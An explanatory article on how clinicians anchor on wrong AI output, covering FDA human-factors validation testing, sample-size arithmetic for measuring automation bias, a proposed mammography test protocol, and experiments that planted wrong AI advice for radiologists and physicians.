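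Thinking aloud may hide anchoring. Bach and colleagues asked doctors to write down their reasons because research suggests that justifying a decision makes people reflect on it, and thinking aloud can have much the same effect. In the sepsis study, doctors described their thinking as if trainees were shadowing them, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone at the end of a shift. Designers should therefore take seriously any anchoring they see in a think-aloud session, but they learn less from seeing none.

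A prototype that shows only correct output cannot reveal whether clinicians would accept a mistake, however many take part. Suppose 31% of radiologists would accept a wrong "benign" result. If five radiologists test the prototype and each sees one, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will accept it. If each has only a 50% chance of seeing one, that falls to 57%.

Designers should include some wrong outputs in their prototypes. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose some real cases that their model had got wrong, to see how clinicians dealt with disagreement. Once a model exists, using its own mistakes seems better than inventing them, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot.

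Prototypes should also include uncertain outputs, because designers who test only confident answers won't discover that users ignore the uncertainty on the screen. When the chatbot in the study by Rahdari and colleagues ranked several options or hedged, clinicians tended to reduce its answer to a single choice. One clinician in effect asked which option it "would actually do", then picked one without going back to the ranking. Another, shown a display with percentages, did not know what to do with a confidence of 63%.

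Neither study compared prototypes with and without such outputs, so the case for including them rests mostly on the arithmetic and on how clinicians responded to them. Researchers also have to decide how much to tell participants beforehand. Zhu and colleagues said during training that the AI could make mistakes, which is fair to participants but may have made them more wary.

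## Summative evaluation: simulated-use tests of the finished system

Once the design is final, the manufacturer has to show that the intended users can use the system safely. It usually does this in a simulation, where mistakes harm nobody and the testers already know the right answers. For the mammogram software, radiologists might read old examinations at a workstation like their own. The standard procedure is good at finding confusing screens but much worse at measuring anchoring, because it involves few people and lasts a day at most.

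### The validation test, step by step

The FDA sets out the procedure in its 2016 human factors guidance. The manufacturer first divides users into groups, separating people who do different tasks with the device or whose knowledge or experience could lead them to make different errors. Breast specialists and general radiologists who read a few mammograms a week would probably count as two groups. Participants should almost never be the manufacturer's employees. For an American submission, they should normally live in the United States, because clinical practice differs between countries.

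Participants then get only the training that real users will get. The FDA wants some time to pass between training and the test, because people forget what they learn. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but a day or more is better if forgetting could lead to errors. The longer gap seems right for testing anchoring, because a radiologist who heard about automation bias an hour ago is likely to check every category with unusual care.

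The scenarios include every critical task, in the order people would naturally do them, and the manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand. A radiologist might open an examination, read it, choose a category and sign the report, and for a suspicious mass, success would mean recommending a biopsy. The manufacturer also has to justify how many times each participant uses the device during the test. A member of the public tests an emergency defibrillator once, because testers would learn nothing about a real emergency from a second attempt. People who use a device all day can test it repeatedly, so the manufacturer of the mammogram software could include a long run of ordinary cases.

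During the test, the moderator interferes as little as possible. Nobody coaches the participants or tells them to read the manual, though it should be within reach if it would be in the hospital. The FDA does not accept thinking aloud at this stage, because people do not normally use devices that way. The testers should reproduce distractions or dim lighting if these could affect how people use the device.

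Observers record use errors and close calls. In a close call, the user makes an error or has difficulty but recovers before any harm results, as when a radiologist enters category 2, looks at the image again and changes it to 4 before signing. Observers cannot see whether someone understands information, so testers ask open, neutral questions about it. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, give the example of a sepsis prediction tool, whose manufacturer should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and the AI's confidence level. These questions are useful, but a doctor could answer them correctly and still follow a wrong alert.

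After the last scenario, an interviewer asks participants about the device in general and then about every error and close call. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start purging an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient, and the observers cannot tell why. They later explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

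Anchoring is harder to find through interviews. The radiologist who settled on category 3 believes that the edges of the mass looked fairly smooth, and she will say so if asked. The FDA recognises that people sometimes fail to notice their errors or give unhelpful explanations. Interviews therefore cannot replace a comparison with unaided readings.

Finally, the manufacturer judges the risk that remains. If serious errors persist, it has to show that reducing them further is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. It cannot promise more training or a reworded manual without data showing that these work, or leave a feasible fix for the next version. In another of the FDA's examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept that risk, since further changes to the interface would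 probably not help. A radiologist might give the same reason for not reading the image before the label, but the manufacturer of her software could still try withholding the label at first.

### Where the number 15 comes from

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants per user group draws on an experiment in Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003). Faulkner had 60 people test a piece of software, then drew random samples of them and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found. The FDA reproduces the results for 100 samples of each size.

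| People in the sample | Problems found by the worst sample | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Beyond 15 people, each extra participant finds few new problems. But these percentages are based only on the problems that the 60 people found between them. A problem that affects one user in 200 would most likely not have come up at all, so missing it would not lower any sample's percentage. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and notes that some types of device may need more.

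Testers in a validation study look for faults in the interface and their causes. The FDA also says that validation is not meant to measure how often an error happens or to apply a numerical pass mark. If one radiologist in 15 reads category 2 as a 2% risk of cancer, the manufacturer has found a bad label and can fix it without knowing how common the mistake is. Anchoring, however, is already known to be possible, and the risk to patients depends on how often it happens.

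### What 15 people can show about anchoring

Suppose 15 radiologists each see one cancer that the software has labelled benign, and all of them reject the label. If a share *p* of all radiologists would accept it, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18

So even after a perfect result, the true rate could be about 18%.

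A test of this size can also easily miss a moderate problem. If 7% of radiologists would accept the label, a figure borrowed from the automation bias rate of Rosbach and colleagues, the chance that none of 15 radiologists does so is 0.93¹⁵, or about 34%.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a manufacturer needs 59 participants and no failures, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 participants and no failures. A good product can easily fail this test. If only 2% of radiologists would accept the wrong label, the software has a 30% chance of getting through 59 participants without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of participants to 93 and the chance of passing to 44%.

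These calculations are useful only if radiologists working alone would almost always find the cancer. If one in five would miss it anyway, a perfect result from 59 people is practically impossible, and the failures are weak evidence about the software. The manufacturer then has to compare radiologists who see the label with others who do not, and 15 people per group are far too few. If three of 15 miss the cancer without the software and six of another 15 miss it with the wrong label, a gap at least that large would arise about 43% of the time even if the label had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%, the manufacturer would need about 82 radiologists in each group.

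### Why more cases do not replace more people

A manufacturer might try to save money by showing four wrong outputs to each of 15 radiologists. If none of them follows a wrong output in the 60 readings, the test seems to show that radiologists follow wrong outputs less than 5% of the time.

But suppose 10% of radiologists accept every benign label and the rest never accept a wrong one. The true rate is 10%, yet there is a 21% chance that the 15 participants include no one who accepts every label, in which case all 60 readings will be right. If each reading came from a different radiologist, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.2%.

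Real differences between people are less extreme. Statisticians describe how alike one person's answers are with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people and 1 if they are always the same. For *n* people with *m* cases each, the number of independent readings is roughly

*nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 readings provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the upper limit after a perfect result is about 12% instead of 5%. The FDA similarly warns in its draft guidance on AI devices that ignoring repeated measurements of the same patient can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

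Extra cases are still useful because a radiologist may reject the label on an obvious mass and accept it on a faint one. If every participant sees the same image, the results depend largely on that image.

### Realistic people in a realistic room

A larger test would not solve every problem. Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, reviewed the usability standards for medical devices on the European market, including IEC 62366-1. They think the standards have plausibly made patients safer, but object that their focus on the user interface may distract designers from errors with other causes. In one example from the standards, a user disregards a low-battery symbol because it is not noticeable enough. Strigini and Gadala point out that the user may have seen the symbol but learned from earlier false warnings to ignore it, in which case a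 brighter symbol could make things worse. Similarly, a radiologist can anchor on a category even when it is easy to read.

Strigini and Gadala also argue that a test of a single use, often the user's first, is unlikely to reveal automation bias or overreliance, because people adapt to automation over time. A radiologist new to the software is probably on her guard, but she may not be six months later. This objection is more serious than the one about small samples, because testing a thousand first-time users would not answer it. They recommend studying users' behaviour and device logs after release. They admit that standards committees have a difficult job, because researchers disagree about the remedies.

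The test setting can also affect the results. Marcilly, Schiro and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of use errors in summative usability tests of medical devices*, asked 140 people to use an auto-injector for anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction. Some did so in a highly realistic setting and others in a simpler one of the kind a manufacturer would accept. The total number of errors was about the same, but the setting affected whether certain errors were detected. Marcilly and colleagues recommend working out how each feature of the environment affects the task before choosing which to reproduce.

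The advice about injectors seems to apply to decision support too, although the two are very different. In a test of the mammogram software, the length of the reading list and the number of interruptions probably matter more than furniture that matches the hospital's, because they affect how long a radiologist spends on each image.

### A test protocol for the mammogram software

A more informative test would combine the usual validation procedure with a reader study. The manufacturer could recruit 60 general radiologists, give them its normal training and bring them back at least a day later. Each would read two lists of old mammograms a week or more apart, one with the software and one without, and half would start with the list without it.

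| List | Examinations | Software output |
|---|---|---|
| With software, first part | 40 | All correct |
| With software, second part | 60 | 54 correct, 3 cancers labelled benign, 3 harmless findings labelled suspicious |
| Without software | 60 | None, but the list includes 6 other examinations that the software gets wrong |

The first 40 examinations give the radiologists time to develop something like normal trust in the software. They should know that it can be wrong, as a hospital would tell them, but not how many errors to expect or when, and nothing marks the start of the second part.

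The test needs 12 examinations that the finished model gets wrong, six of each kind. Half of the radiologists read six examinations with the software and the other six without it, and the remaining radiologists do the reverse. This gives 30 readings of each examination with the wrong label and 30 without. Someone outside the design team should draw the 12 at random from the model's known errors, because the manufacturer could otherwise pick the ones that are easiest to spot.

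This arrangement gives an unaided comparison without anyone judging the same examination twice. Engler (2026), in *UX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte*, a set of slides by a German usability consultant, criticises measures of reliance that require people to judge a case without AI first. This is not always possible, and it changes how thoroughly they think about the case. That would be a particular problem here, because the product shows its label from the start.

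Time pressure should come from the work itself. The testers could give the radiologists as much time for the list as a busy hospital would, and interrupt them with phone calls. The FDA does not want testers to time tasks unless speed matters clinically, so the radiologists' speed should not affect their score.

For each examination, the testers record the category the radiologist assigned and score whether she recommended the right action. A radiologist who assigns category 3 to a mass that needs a biopsy fails, even though she disagreed with the software's 2. If she would have chosen 5 without the software but chooses 4 after seeing its wrong label, she passes, but the testers can still see the label's influence in the categories.

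### Choosing the pass criterion

The manufacturer should fix the pass criterion before the test and base it on harm to patients. In the earlier illustration, 5 women in 1,000 had cancer and the software labelled one in ten of these cancers benign, so 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women had a correct label and 0.5 had a wrong one. Suppose an earlier study found that correct labels raise the detection rate by 3 percentage points. Clinicians would then find an extra 0.135 cancers per 1,000 women (4.5 × 0.03). Wrong labels would cancel this benefit if they raised the miss rate by 27 percentage points, since 0.5 × 0.27 is also 0.135.

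The manufacturer might tolerate an increase of at most 10 points, which would cancel out a little over a third of the benefit. The software would pass if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the increase were below 10 points.

The analysis uses one figure per radiologist, so that several readings by one person are not counted as if they came from different people. The figure is the share she missed of the three cancers shown with the wrong label, minus the share she missed of the three she read without the software. If these 60 figures have a standard deviation of 35 points, the upper limit is about 7.5 points above their average, so the software passes only if the average increase is below about 2.5 points. With 15 radiologists, the upper limit would be about 16 points above the average, so software that had no effect on the miss rate would usually fail.

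Harmless findings marked as suspicious need their own criterion, because unnecessary biopsies also harm patients. The interviews and search for causes that the FDA calls for are still necessary. If one radiologist reads the 2 as a percentage, the manufacturer should fix the label even if the averages are good.

This adds up to 9,600 readings, or 160 hours of radiologists' time at one minute per reading. That is much more than a normal validation test requires, but it is feasible for a company that plans to sell the software to many hospitals.

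### How planted errors change vigilance

The software labels a cancer benign in three of this test's 100 examinations, compared with one in 2,000 in the earlier illustration, so the error is 60 times as common in the test as in practice. A radiologist who catches one of these errors may begin to check everything. Strigini and Gadala cite research suggesting that a single error can reverse a user's trust, which is then difficult to regain. The test could therefore make radiologists look more careful than they will be at work.

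The manufacturer can reduce this problem by separately analysing the first wrong output each radiologist sees, since they have not yet had a chance to catch another. That gives one reading per radiologist. The manufacturer could also plant only one false reassurance in each list, which is 20 times the real rate, but it would then need three times as many radiologists to get the same number of readings.

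Simulation may also bias the measured rate upward. Radiologists know that no patient will go without treatment because of their answers, and some may take less care than they would with a real patient. The measured rate is therefore not a reliable minimum for the rate in practice.

### Use error or model error?

A wrong label that radiologists accept can be both a fault in the model and a use error. In another example from the FDA's 2016 guidance, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given many false alarms. The FDA treats this as a use error, and the first remedy it lists is to reduce false alarms. Classifying a problem as a use error therefore doesn't excuse the manufacturer from improving the model.

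The unaided readings help to separate misses caused by the software from those caused by difficult images. Suppose 60 radiologists see one false reassurance each and 21 miss the cancer, when about 12 would have missed it without the software. The label then accounts for about nine of the misses and the difficulty of the images for the other 12, though interviews could not establish which misses were which.

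The interviews can also lead manufacturers to mistake use errors for abnormal use. IEC 62366-1 suggests using them to identify abnormal use, by asking whether the participant understood the right way to use the device and deliberately did something else. Strigini and Gadala worry that this could exclude behaviour that the design encourages, such as widening an alarm's limits because its false alarms are distracting. Similarly, a radiologist might say that she knew she should read the image first but was falling behind. The manufacturer should still count that as a use error.

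### Guidance written for AI

Some experts have begun to adapt usability guidance to AI. Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published a practical guide in the journal NEJM AI, *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which TU Dresden (2026) announced in March. It covers seven risks, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*, a summary by the Dresden research centre that led the work:

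- Users misunderstand the output.
- They trust the system too much or too little.
- They show automation bias.
- They lose skills.
- They suffer stress from the technology.
- They use the system for purposes beyond its original scope, or "indication creep".
- They make errors when the system changes or has several operating modes.

A simulated-use test can address the first three, as well as errors with operating modes. Lost skills and indication creep take longer to develop, and Mathias and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for misuse and overreliance after release. Their recommendations are deliberately general, and they still plan to try them on real devices. For now, the guide is more useful as a checklist for the risk analysis than as a test method.

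*Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024) is a position paper by specialists from consultancies and device manufacturers, including Siemens, Philips and Stryker. They go through IEC 62366-1 step by step and recommend ways to identify, evaluate and reduce the use-related risks of AI. Their paper is the basis for IEC/TS 62366-3, a planned addition to the standard. That document will offer guidance but no requirements, according to the proposal in BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices*.

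Engler, who helped edit the position paper, reported in August 2026 that the draft did not yet go far beyond the existing standard. It dealt mainly with software that presents a finished result, such as a cell count, and the only cognitive bias it described was confirmation bias. The additions Engler wanted included automation bias and summative methods for systems based on language models.

### Chatbots and updates

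Engler thinks existing test methods largely work for software that presents a finished result. With a language model, the same scenario can produce a different conversation each time, so repeating a test with 15 people per group will give different results. Manufacturers would need to test many more conversations, but having a moderator and an observer present for all of them would take too much work. Engler suggests letting some participants work unobserved and analysing logs and screen recordings. Another option is to test usability within a clinical study, where an experienced specialist diagnoses the same patients and the researchers investigate every disagreement.

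A manufacturer could also record a wrong answer from the chatbot and show it to every participant. That would make the test repeatable, but participants could not ask follow-up questions, which may be how a careful doctor would discover the mistake.

Updates raise a different problem, because a new model can change how people rely on software that looks the same. In May 2026 the FDA finalised its guidance on human factors information for marketing submissions. A briefing for manufacturers, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the company improves the algorithm without changing the interface, it can state that the change does not affect human factors and summarise its earlier evaluation. It does not have to submit a new validation test, although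 the FDA leaves the company to decide, under its own procedures, whether to run one.

That is reasonable for buttons and labels, but a more accurate model may give users less reason to check it. Suppose an update to the mammogram software halves its false reassurances, from one in 2,000 mammograms to one in 4,000. If radiologists used to follow 30% of them and now follow 60%, the software will cause as many missed cancers as before.

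## Experiments that plant wrong AI advice

Researchers can find out how often clinicians follow wrong AI output by supplying it on purpose. They choose the cases, decide which ones the AI will get wrong, and often write its answers themselves, so they don't have to wait for errors that are rare in practice.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose radiologists rate 60% of a set of difficult mammograms correctly when working alone, 80% with right advice, and 40% with wrong advice. Comparing wrong advice with right advice gives a gap of 40 points, but half of that gap is the benefit of right advice. Compared with no AI, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 20 points. Two of the main experiments measured only the gap between right and wrong advice.

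### Radiologists and a pretend AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. There was no AI, and the researchers had chosen the suggested categories themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

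| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

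The measure captures anchoring as well as automation bias, because any incorrect category counts as a mistake, even if it differs from the AI's. Readers made mistakes in both directions. When the AI suggested too high a category, which in a clinic could lead to a needless biopsy, inexperienced readers had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced readers.

Nobody read the mammograms without advice, so it is uncertain how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 70% of those 12 mammograms correctly by themselves, the suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 percentage points. If the images were hard and they would have rated only 30% correctly, the drop was about 10 points.

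### Trained physicians and a faulty chatbot

With language models, the wrong advice comes as a written argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

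Three physicians graded the answers, without knowing who had received which advice, on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

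Each error probably lowered scores by more than these averages show. If the averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the advice affected only those who read it, their loss on each flawed case was closer to 40 points.

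Every participant had taken the AI training course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. The group's later trial of nudges, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only AI-trained physicians. The first trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians without AI would have scored above or below 73.3%.

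### When results contradict the AI

Doctors sometimes find out how their patients fared, which might help them notice a bad AI system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

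The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
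|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians trusted the classification and failed to learn from the evidence. This seems a little harsh for the useful drug. An average participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. If recoveries were independent, the recovery rates in the two groups would differ by at least 20 percentage points about one time in six, even with a meaningless label. Vinas and colleagues had not told participants whether the system was validated or experimental, and they suspect that most assumed it was validated. A physician who assumed this had reason to keep some trust in the classification after so few patients.

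In the second, more damning experiment, an average participant saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, yet rated the drug as moderately effective. Some of this error had little to do with AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients would get better anyway. The experiment had no group without labels, so it could not measure how much the AI added. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to an AI. The new experiments establish that a label can influence which patients a physician treats, and therefore what she can learn. For example, a physician who rarely treats "less sensitive" patients sees few of them recover on the drug.

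### Comparisons with no advice

Some experiments do include unaided judgements. In Hedman and colleagues' eardrum study, which used a made-up AI, participants saw each photograph for 30 seconds, first without and then with the AI's probabilities for the three diagnoses. On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6 on those photographs but rose on the others, so participants may have sensed a problem without knowing how to respond.

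Based on the earlier counts of changed answers, right advice raised accuracy by about 11 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 17. If participants kept responding this way, the AI would improve their overall accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 39% of photographs. This rough estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is more reasonable for an ear infection than for cancer.

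Clinicians can also make omission errors, in which they miss a finding because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts, in a set with an unusually large number of AI errors. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This 32-point drop is larger than the one in the eardrum study, but it is imprecise because there were only ten readers.

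In an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025), dermatologists were much harder to sway. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own in 487 of 569 cases (86%), compared with 46% in the eardrum study. But when they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 10% of cases, so the AI barely improved their accuracy. They seem to have resisted its errors more because they were generally reluctant to use it than because they were good at spotting its mistakes.

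Medical students showed the opposite tendency in a teaching exercise without planted errors. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year students rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same rated it, which suggests that they knew it had influenced them but could not reliably tell whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot, and some students would probably have changed their rankings anyway.

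### Does apparent accuracy cause anchoring?

These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but not that clinicians follow it because the system seems to perform well. To test that, researchers would have to change what clinicians believe about the AI while keeping the cases and the advice the same. Dratsch and colleagues began the mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions, presumably to create trust, but they showed these to every radiologist. They had no comparison group that first saw a few obvious mistakes, so it is unclear how much the correct suggestions affected the results, if at all.

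A few experiments have instead varied the stated source of the advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, and two of the eight suggestions each participant saw were wrong. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice as lower in quality, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate under either label, and wrong advice reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis seen first may anchor physicians and lead them to look for features that agree with it, whoever supplied it.

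A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, and this time physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. Physicians in the first experiment, who had also seen wrong advice, rated the correct "AI" advice lower than those in the second did, possibly because people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. If so, a record without visible mistakes improves clinicians' opinion of a system. But the two experiments used different volunteers, and in the first, physicians' opinions of the advice had little to do with whether they followed it.

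In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) controlled the stated accuracy more carefully. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge whether invented patients had a bacterial urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a test result. Some physicians were told that the result came from an AI that analyses patient data, and others that it came from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test. Both groups were told that their test had the same sensitivity and specificity. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI.

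Physicians who did use the AI misread it by treating its positive and negative results as equally informative. They didn't make this mistake with a dipstick that detects an enzyme from white blood cells, which has a sensitivity of about 81% and a specificity of about 58%. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result from such a test raises the chance to 66% and a negative one lowers it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. Because the physicians didn't allow for this with the AI, they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. They also reacted to a dipstick result shown beside the AI's even when they knew the AI's result already incorporated it, which is the double counting described earlier.

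The Danish physicians gave the AI too little weight, while the radiologists went along with a pretend AI, so the word "AI" alone does not make clinicians defer. The Danish physicians knew that the test was fairly inaccurate, had already committed to an estimate and had not watched the AI get ten cases right in a row. Any of these could explain the difference, and nobody has tested them against each other.

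The most direct attempt to change clinicians' attitudes is a pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. Before reading 15 mammograms, radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or watched no video. They tended to follow the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, whichever video they had seen. A pilot could easily miss a modest effect, and a general video about AI is a weaker influence than months of working with a system that is nearly always right.

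Clinicians' stated opinions of an AI also predict their behaviour poorly. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were not detectably more influenced by its labels. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

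The evidence that apparent accuracy causes clinicians to anchor on AI advice is weak. The idea is plausible, and it is consistent with research on first impressions and with the experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues overstated an AI's accuracy. But Rastogi's participants were lay people, and all of them heard the same overstatement. A simple experiment could test the idea better. Researchers could show half of a group of radiologists ten correct suggestions and the other half seven correct and three plainly wrong ones, then give everyone the same 40 mammograms with the same advice.

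### Does experience protect clinicians?

The very experienced readers in the mammography experiment were less affected by wrong advice than the others, and the same pattern appears in several imaging studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45% of cases with the wrong estimate, compared with 77% with the sensible one. Residents in their fourth and fifth years did so in 89% of cases with the wrong estimate and 91% with the sensible one.

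*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans with such false marks as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, likewise describes medical students as more deferential to wrong AI advice than experienced primary care physicians.

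According to the Italian news agency LaPresse, Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda claimed the reverse in a letter in NEJM AI about the Qazi trial. They wrote that physicians with more than ten years of experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues. Branda says this is because chatbots sound confident and people mistake fluency for competence. He adds that training in AI can make doctors more vulnerable by giving them a sense of mastery that makes them less cautious.

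This is weak evidence against the imaging results. Only 22 physicians in the trial received flawed advice, so any comparison by years of practice compares only a few people in each group. The trial did not test the explanation about training, because it had no untrained physicians. The imaging studies are also small, with only five very experienced readers in the mammography experiment, but their effects are in the same direction.

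Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure protection. Hedman and colleagues reported accuracy on the three misleading photographs for four levels of experience:

| Participants | Alone | With wrong advice | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
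| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

The most experienced doctors were the most accurate with wrong advice, but mainly because they had been the most accurate without it. Their accuracy fell by slightly more points than any other group's, though by a smaller share than the students'. The same could be true of the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. They may have resisted the suggestions or just been better at reading those 12 mammograms, and the experiment had no unaided readings to compare.

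Some data therefore support skill at the task as one explanation. Another is that experienced clinicians recognise bad advice, which fits the residents' ratings. Among fourth- and fifth-year residents, median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when the estimate was sensible to 1 when it was wrong, compared with a fall from 4 to 3 among junior residents. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues caution that senior residents may have dismissed any advice that contradicted their first impression, which would lead them to reject good advice too. The eardrum results are evidence against this as a general rule, because the most experienced doctors in that study were the most willing to accept a correction.

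The form of the advice may also matter. Xu, a Columbia researcher quoted in the report, suggests that an expert can check an AI's explanation against what she knows, while a novice treats the explanation as part of the evidence. Branda thinks that fluent text makes experts less wary too. A trial could settle this by giving the same doctors the same wrong diagnosis, sometimes as a label alone and sometimes as a well-written argument, but none of these studies did.

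"Experience" also means different things in different studies. The senior residents had only four or five years of training, but they had recently completed a rotation in breast imaging. A physician with 20 years in a clinic may rarely have seen the diseases in a set of test cases. Recent practice at the task probably predicts who will catch an error better than years since graduation do, though these experiments did not separate the two.

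There is also little evidence that some individuals are especially prone to follow wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues showed each radiologist only two X-rays with wrong advice. They found that 28% misdiagnosed both and another 28% got both right, and they describe the first group as susceptible. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each X-ray right, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, which is close to the observed results.

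### Planted errors and real ones

The researchers' choice of errors affects all these results. In the residents' study, some of the false risk estimates were so far from the written findings that a senior resident could reject them immediately. In the eardrum study, the wrong advice happened to accompany photographs that participants already found hard. In the chest X-ray study, the gap between results with right and wrong advice was large for two cases where the disease was in places physicians often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A real model's errors may be easier or harder to catch than any of these, so a rate from one experiment is weak evidence about another product.

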